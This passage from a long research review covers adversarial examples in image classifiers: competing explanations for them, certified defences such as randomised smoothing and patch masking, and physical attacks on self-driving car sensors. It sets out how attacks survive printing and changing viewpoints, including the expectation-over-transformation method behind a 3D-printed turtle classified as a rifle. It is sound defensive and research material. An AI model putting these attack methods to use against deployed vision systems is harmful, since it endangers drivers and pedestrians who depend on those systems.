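Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar result for their artificial problem. When the weak features are slightly more informative, a linear classifier that minimises an ordinary loss reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. If it is trained on the worst-case loss instead, it uses the strong feature and reaches 95% on both measures.

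Some of the weakness in trained networks may also come from their initial weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, already have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Ordinary training would have to remove them, but its objective does not require this.

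Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may help explain why networks learn fragile solutions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This is efficient when few features are active at a time, because they interfere little. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, and the interference adds up. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

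They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and, apart from one dip, made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they could test only this second effect, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed those values more accurately in more robust versions of the network. Less superposition would produce this result, but the result does not establish that superposition makes real image networks vulnerable. If it does, a robust network can represent fewer features than a fragile one of the same size, which could explain some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

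## Explanations from what networks learn (2019 to 2026)

Networks in use are much more fragile than the geometric theorems require. Since 2019, some researchers have looked for the cause in what networks learn from training images and how they store it.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as visible features such as ears or tails. An attacker can make them indicate the wrong label by changing the pixels slightly.

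They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

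Suppose an attacker can shift either of two features by 0.1. A feature with an average agreement of 0.8 falls only to 0.7, so it is robust. A feature with an average agreement of 0.05 falls to −0.05 and points to the wrong class. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem were like the second feature, and Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether real photographs also contain such features.

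Their main experiment trains a network on nothing but attacked images with wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A person sees a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
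5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the target class either at random or by a fixed rule, for example labelling every cat "deer". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes:

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
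| Attacked images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned the visible shapes would label a normal cat "deer" and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something else that the attack put into the images and that also occurs in normal photographs of the target class.

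This may also explain transfer. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Attacks built for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

In a further experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the training image. The adjusted photograph should contain few features that the robust network does not use. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images was somewhat robust, whereas one trained on images made the same way with an ordinary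 network had almost no robustness.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond and published six comments with replies in August 2019. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), lists no failed replications. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each rebuilt the wrong-label experiment and found that it worked.

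They disagreed about what it meant. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the attack had simply added faint traces of robust features. When the target classes are random, the visible content doesn't predict the label, so even a trace could be worth learning. Goh trained a linear classifier on the wrong-label images using only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on normal images was 23.5% with random targets but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, with the fixed rule. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger share of the random-target result than Goh's comparison implies, and the fixed-rule result is better evidence for non-robust features.

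*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment works without any attack. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In another version, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on these labelled pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that training on the wrong labels is a form of distillation, a method used to compress networks, because the labels contain information about the network that produced them.

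Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They accept the description but say that one network passes its features to the other, which is their own hypothesis. If the attack had relied on patterns with no value for normal photographs, the new network would have learned those patterns and failed the test.

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful features. The attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class and, at the same time, the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class. It therefore looks for a change that fools one network and leaves the others unaffected. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with these images:

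| Attack | Transfers to a new network | Trained network's accuracy, true labels | Trained network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column shows how often the trained network gives a normal image the wrong label that the rule attached to its class. A network that had learned from the visible picture would make this mistake. With Nakkiran's attack, the network learned almost entirely from the visible picture. The original attacks fooled their target at least 98.6% of the time in all four cases, so a network evidently has many adversarial examples that reflect no pattern in the data.

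Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier withstands pixel changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after pixel changes of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

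Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a model's bugs will not remove those. They pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other models, and that training on them did not teach a model anything useful, as expected if transfer is linked to useful features. This seems right, and it limits the theory to transferable attacks, which matter most when an attacker cannot see the model.

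Their other reply is weaker. They say that networks trained on the fixed-rule images rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures support this for L2 attacks, by 33.2% to 27.3%, but for L∞ attacks the visible features had more influence.

### Are the features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether patterns that help only with labelling should count as features. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they made sets of CIFAR-10 images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One method used labels, and the other three trained networks without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. A simple classifier then used what each network had learned.

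They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original photographs. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. The non-robust features therefore look like shortcuts specific to a training method. They can still do harm, because a classifier trained with labels depends on them.

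Li and colleagues cast more doubt on the experiment with cleaned data. Under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the best classifier trained on robust features alone was only 18.9% accurate. Either the procedure leaves many non-robust features in the images, or a network can be vulnerable to attack without them.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Superposition could make a network fragile even if every feature were sensible, because overlapping features interfere with one another. In the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, the input features x pass through a smaller number of hidden values h and come out as a reconstruction x′:

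h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where W holds the weights, b is a learned offset for each feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The network can hide slight interference with a negative offset. If the offset is −0.2, a stray signal of 0.1 disappears. An attacker who raises many overlapping features slightly, so that their stray signals add up to 0.5, gets 0.3 through.

Researchers varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Under attacks designed against individual features, vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per hidden dimension. Under gradient attacks, vulnerability dipped where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along the same line.

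Making features rarer also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make networks with more superposition look less fragile. Adversarial training cut the average overlap between features by about half. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

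The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker because it relies on how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the network's internal values. Reconstruction is better in robust versions of the network, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training concentrates the values in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

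They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. Normal images activated 126 on average, compared with 351 for images attacked with PGD and only 128 for images attacked with FGSM. The PGD figure is consistent with attacks recruiting many interfering features. A comparison with random noise of the same size would make this evidence more convincing, since any unusual input might activate extra features.

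### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues started from the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. For class c, it contains every image x for which the network's probability p(c | x) is greater than 0.9.

Nobody can list every member of such a set, so they sampled from it. Each sample starts as random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search moves the pixels up the gradient of the class's log-probability, clips them to the valid range, and stops once the probability passes 0.9.

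They then measured how many directions the samples vary in. The covariance matrix of the samples has one eigenvalue λ per direction, equal to the variance in that direction, and the participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the variances in three directions are 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If they are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2. If all the variance lies in one direction, the ratio is 1.

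For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

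CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions by scoring their similarity, gave much the same result. A photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 against "an image of a cat", and the samples had to score at least 0.6. They still looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000. The set of matching images was just as large for a caption of random letters.

Their explanation for adversarial examples is that a set which extends in nearly every direction is close to every image. They illustrated it with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point is approximately

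(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a squared 1/6 on average, and the point has to cover that difference in each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat. In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the ellipsoid shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

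The theory predicts that robust networks have smaller manifolds that lie further from a random image. As robust accuracy rose across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust, and the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. For a few classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140 in the most robust networks, the search turned noise into a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

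### Cause or symptom?

Because the searches start from random noise, the high participation ratio and the short distance are largely two measurements of the same fragility. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum. If a network is fragile, the search stops after a short move and the samples are still almost pure noise. Salvatore and colleagues checked that searches starting from photographs cover similar distances, but that does not settle whether the high dimension comes from the noise.

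The threshold of 0.9 may also favour the prediction. Ordinary networks often classify photographs with 95% confidence or more, while robust ones have 60% to 70% confidence even when they are right. A set defined by 90% confidence could therefore be smaller in a robust network partly because the network is less confident overall.

The figure for people is not quite comparable either, because it describes a collection of photographs, and people also recognise a cat in a drawing or under a layer of noise. A robust classifier must likewise accept every image within the perturbation budget around each photograph, which adds variation in all 3,072 directions. The useful target is therefore a set that extends only slightly in most directions, rather than one with only 10 or 20 dimensions.

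None of the 18 networks had been trained to shrink its manifolds, so the study shows only a correlation between robustness and a smaller ratio, and adversarial training could have caused both. The measurements do show that networks, including CLIP, which was not trained on fixed classes, assign high confidence to vast numbers of images that mean nothing to people.

### Attacks that mislead people

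If adversarial examples come from patterns that only networks use, they should have little effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 volunteers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They altered images to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra layer that blurred the image as the eye does. Volunteers saw a picture, for example of a cat or a dog, for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a black-and-white pattern, and pressed one of two buttons.

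The perturbation could change each colour value by up to 32 of the 255 steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. It was visible, but someone with time to look would still have named the original animal. To check that the attack did more than spoil the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation turned upside down. In another test, the picture showed neither animal, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and the volunteer had to choose "cat" or "dog". The researchers found that the attacks influenced people's choices.

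Attacks computed on a robust network may fool people even without brief viewing times. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks can strongly change the category people see and steer them to a chosen one. In one condition, the perturbations disrupted about 90% of people's answers. Perturbations from ordinary networks did not have this effect. The experiments mainly used one network design and perturbations limited by L2 norm. The results fit the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues that some attacks on a record-holding robust network also misled the people who checked them.

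People also have some insight into what networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Under all of these explanations, attacks on robust networks should look more meaningful to people, so the human studies cannot distinguish between them. The explanations could all be true. A network might learn fragile patterns from its data, store them in superposition, and as a result classify almost any noise as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole manifold shrinks in robust networks. But a network that stopped using thousands of fragile patterns would also stop responding to many directions in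 pixel space, which could shrink the manifold.

Experiments that change one proposed cause at a time would be more informative. If non-robust features are the main cause, ordinary training on data with none of them should produce a robust network. If superposition is the main cause, that network should stay fragile as long as it packs many features into few dimensions, and giving it more dimensions for the same features should make it more robust. Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition directly only in their toy networks, because there is no method yet for doing so in a real one.

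Researchers could test the exponential misalignment explanation by training a network to give low confidence to noise, without showing it any photographs altered by an attack. If the network's manifolds shrank and its robust accuracy rose, their high dimension would look like a cause of its vulnerability. If the network rejected noise but small changes to photographs still fooled it easily, the high dimension would be a symptom.

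Researchers could use existing tools to test whether Nakkiran's non-transferable adversarial examples work by interference. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues does not explain these examples, because they contain no features that another network can learn. If interference is the cause, a sparse autoencoder should show the examples activating many unrelated features in the network they fool and far fewer in a separately trained copy.

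## Guarantees by proof and what they cover (2018 to 2026)

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness at a given radius, so from about 2018 more researchers tried to prove a lower bound. This bound, called certified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within that radius alters the prediction.

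The most direct way to prove that a prediction is stable is to express the network and the permitted input changes as constraints for a solver. A complete verifier either proves stability or produces a counterexample. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). By 2019 no exact method had worked on networks larger than about 100,000 neurons, and even those networks needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn. Most later work therefore uses methods that prove less but work on larger networks.

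### Randomised smoothing

The method that first scaled to ImageNet adds noise to the image and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ),

where η is random noise, drawn for each colour value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability pA and the runner-up pB, the prediction of g cannot change within an L2 distance of

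R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f assigns class A to a share pA of the original cloud, so we look for the f that would lose the most votes for A after the shift. That f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, the same extreme case as in the geometric arguments that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Its share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The formula for R gives the same distance when pB = 1 − pA. Since no other f does worse, the guarantee holds for a network of any design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

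With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over them can move each by about 0.003, or three-quarters of a brightness step on the 255-step scale. The noise has a typical length of 194, so the base classifier has to recognise images that are disturbed far more than the guarantee covers. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained it on noisy images.

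Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. A radiologist could wait that long for a scan result, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 1.5 km in that time. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

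Using fewer copies shrinks the guaranteed radius. Even if 100 copies all receive the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.933, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 0.75. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

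Later versions clean up the noisy copies before classifying them. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise, removing it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), and passing the result to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single classifier f.

### Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

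Bound propagation replaces each input value with an interval and calculates, layer by layer, an interval containing every possible result. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no input within the original intervals can change the prediction. The calculated intervals are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up with depth, so researchers also track some relations between neurons and train networks to keep the bounds tight. The method suits the L∞ budgets used in most attack research, but the networks it is used on remain small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026)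 still uses a seven-layer network for its tests on CIFAR-10.

Lipschitz networks limit how much a change to the input can grow as it passes through the layers. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. Lipschitz networks hold each layer's constant at 1, for instance with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. If the top score leads the next by M, the certified L2 radius is M/(L√2), so a lead of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35 when L is 1. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling. But attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no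 transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### The accuracy that researchers have certified

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled Lipschitz networks up to two billion weights. GenEllips, the method of *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), builds on the internal representations of pretrained networks. HyCAS, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), uses random noise. The 2019 figures are there as history:

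| Images | Method | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GenEllips (2026) | 0.25 | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | GenEllips (2026) | 0.5 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | HyCAS (2026) | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | GenEllips (2026) | 1.0 | 40.5% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 49% |
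| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 37% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | HyCAS (2026) | 1.5 | 32.7% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 2.0 | 19% |
| ImageNet | HyCAS (2026) | 2.0 | 24.8% |

The ImageNet rows probably understate what is possible, because the GenEllips paper reports that smoothing with diffusion models still does better on ImageNet, though it takes 9 to 12 times as long to run. HyCAS also certified 61.9% of chest X-rays from a public collection at a radius of 0.5, and 41.4% at 1.0.

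At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies fewer images than smoothing did seven years earlier. Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is still unsuitable for security, because it takes thousands of runs per image and can certify a wrong radius. The number of runs seems the stronger objection, because reducing the permitted chance of a wrong radius from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

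None of these figures is directly comparable with the RobustBench record for CIFAR-10, which is for an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 8 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee with an L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ changes only up to 2.3 steps. Covering all changes up to 8 steps would take a radius of 1.74.

### Patches of a known size

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a guarantee against it needs a different proof. Certified patch defences assume that the attacker can change every pixel inside one square region. The region can be anywhere in the image, but its maximum size is fixed in advance.

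PatchCleanser, published in 2022, covers parts of the image with masks spaced so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The defence classifies the image under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, they must be right, since one of them came from an image without the patch. If they disagree, the defence takes each masked image whose answer differs from the majority, adds every possible second mask in turn, and accepts the answer only if it never changes. The right answer passes this check, but a wrong one changes when the second mask hides the patch. The guarantee holds for every image that the network classifies correctly under all pairs of masks.

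Seven mask positions per side are enough for a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and 64-pixel masks. That makes 49 masks, or 1,225 combinations to check when counting both single masks and pairs. If the patch were 40 pixels wide, a single mask might not cover all of it, and the proof would no longer apply.

PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, with 83.9% clean accuracy, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 75.5% for the same patch size with a single round of masks. Their design hides every possible patch under exactly k masks, and when the answers for the masked images disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly k times. An attacker who could make a wrong class appear exactly k times among the other masked images could apparently get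 that class returned, so the 75.5% is weaker evidence than the older 62.1%.

These proofs start from a clean image, but in deployment it is unknown whether the input is clean. The usual masking certificate requires every masked version of an image to get the same label as the unmasked one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that this certificate can never cover an image that is misclassified because of a patch, since the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certifies 63.5% of clean ImageNet images against a 16-pixel patch and 53.4% against a 32-pixel patch, but it certified none of the successfully attacked images in the MRCert tests. MRCert, which uses up to four masks at once, certified 35.1% of the successfully attacked images for the smaller patch.

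Certifying images against more than one patch is harder still. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor a leading smoothing-based defence could certify any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

### From certificate to security

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a valid certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. A classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% of the votes is useless, yet all its predictions would be certified. The system may also certify the wrong label for an attacked image, for example if an attacker pushes a picture of a stop sign far enough into the "speed limit" region.

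This objection is weaker against attackers who stay within the budget, because the distance between two images is the same measured from either one. Suppose a camera image has a certified radius of 1.16, and the attacker changed the original by less than that. The original then lies within the radius, so the model gives it the same label, and the attack cannot have changed the prediction. The label may still be wrong, but only if the model also misclassifies the original.

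But real attackers have no reason to stay within the radius. A 16 × 16 pixel sticker alters 768 colour values. If each changes by the full range, the L2 length of the change is 27.7, about 24 times the radius in the example. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can also change many pixels by large amounts. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover such geometric changes.

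An attacker can also try to make the system abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a change smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system often declines to answer. A car must still act without an answer about the object ahead, even though the system has not made a wrong prediction. A hospital can pass the scan to a doctor, but this takes up the doctor's time.

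Certificates can also help attackers find adversarial examples, because an attacker who knows the certified radius around an image can search only outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This does not stop an attacker who has the model's weights and can compute the certificate directly. The guarantee inside the radius holds even when the attacker knows the certificate.

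Programs that issue certificates can be wrong even when the theorem behind them is right. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo, a Lipschitz method, that found exploitable flaws in its reference code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

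Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards. That is a good reason to state the radius, the norm and the assumptions every time, but it doesn't make the proof less valuable. Later attacks cut the published accuracy of many tested defences to almost nothing, whereas no attack can lower the accuracy guaranteed by a correct proof, as long as the program implements the proof correctly and the attacker stays within its assumptions.

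### Small controllers

Proof has been most useful where a network has few inputs and engineers can write down what it must never do. Katz and colleagues tried their 2017 solver, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The solver proved that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

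This proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, whereas an image certificate covers only small changes to one picture. The proof was possible because five numbers can define "straight ahead and approaching". Nobody has comparably defined a pedestrian in terms of 150,528 colour values. Engineers could prove similar properties of a small braking controller, but the proof would take the distance to the pedestrian as an input, and an attacker could still fool the camera network that estimates that distance.

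## Attacks on the cameras and sensors of self-driving cars (2016 to 2026)

An attacker can alter the signs, light and heat that a car's sensors record, but usually cannot edit the images inside its computer. A physical attack therefore works only if the perturbation survives printing, changing light, a moving camera and the sensor's processing. Before 2016, nobody had measured how often perturbations survived these conditions.

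### Printed images

Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3. They did not design the perturbations to survive this process. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each attack and each limit on how much a pixel value could change. With the FGSM attack, 87.5% of the adversarial examples still fooled the network after printing and photography when the limit was 16 brightness steps, and 38.9% did when it was 2.

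More refined attacks survived printing and photographing less well. With a budget of 16 steps, the iterative attack that aims for the least likely class reduced the network's accuracy to 1% on the digital files but only to 60% on the photographs. Depending on the budget, 72% to 90% of its adversarial examples stopped working once photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing easily destroy. In a separate test on digital files, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect.

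*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and a newer phone. This time, ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations failed, mainly because the printer distorted them. The researchers then computed the loss from the network's predictions on the photographed printouts. They approximated the gradient through the printer and camera with a technique much like BPDA, which had broken many defences. This reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, with budgets of 16 steps or fewer.

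### The objection from distance and angle

Kurakin and colleagues had pointed the camera straight at the page in normal indoor light. But as a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the image and the viewing angle changes. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this makes the threat to cars negligible. They reasoned that even if an altered sign fools the network at one distance, the car will recognise it at others, so a majority vote over the video frames will give the right answer.

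They attacked YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a whole scene, allowing changes of up to 51 brightness steps, a large limit. They printed 100 stop signs and their altered versions on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, 32% to 78% of the attacks failed, depending on the method. At 1.5 metres, 82% to 93% failed, but YOLO recognised only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so these figures come from few images.

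In a road test, researchers attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run, it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it correctly in all the others.

Greater distance did not always make the attacks less effective. In a test against a sign classifier, FGSM examples failed 70% of the time at 0.5 metres but only 22% at 1.5 metres, apparently because their coarser pattern was easier to see from further away. More importantly, Lu and colleagues had computed every perturbation for a single digital image, without allowing for a moving camera. They recognised this gap and asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

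### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by including the changes of view in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

E[ log P( target | t(x′) ) ] − λ · E[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ].

Here x is the original, t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. The first term rewards patterns that the network classifies as the target class under many transformations. The second penalises the visible difference d between the altered and original objects, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

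Suppose the attacker wants a pattern to work from two views. One pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from nearby and 0.001 from further away, for an average log-probability of −3.46. Another gives 0.6 and 0.5, for an average of −0.60. The method selects the second pattern because its average is higher. That pattern is less convincing at close range but works from both places. In practice, the program draws a new batch of random views at every step and averages their gradients.

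For solid objects, x is the colouring of the surface and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printers. They printed a turtle designed to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle. The model did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different sides, gave another wrong answer in 16, and recognised the turtle in only 2. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the model gave that answer in 59% of photographs and another wrong answer in 31%.

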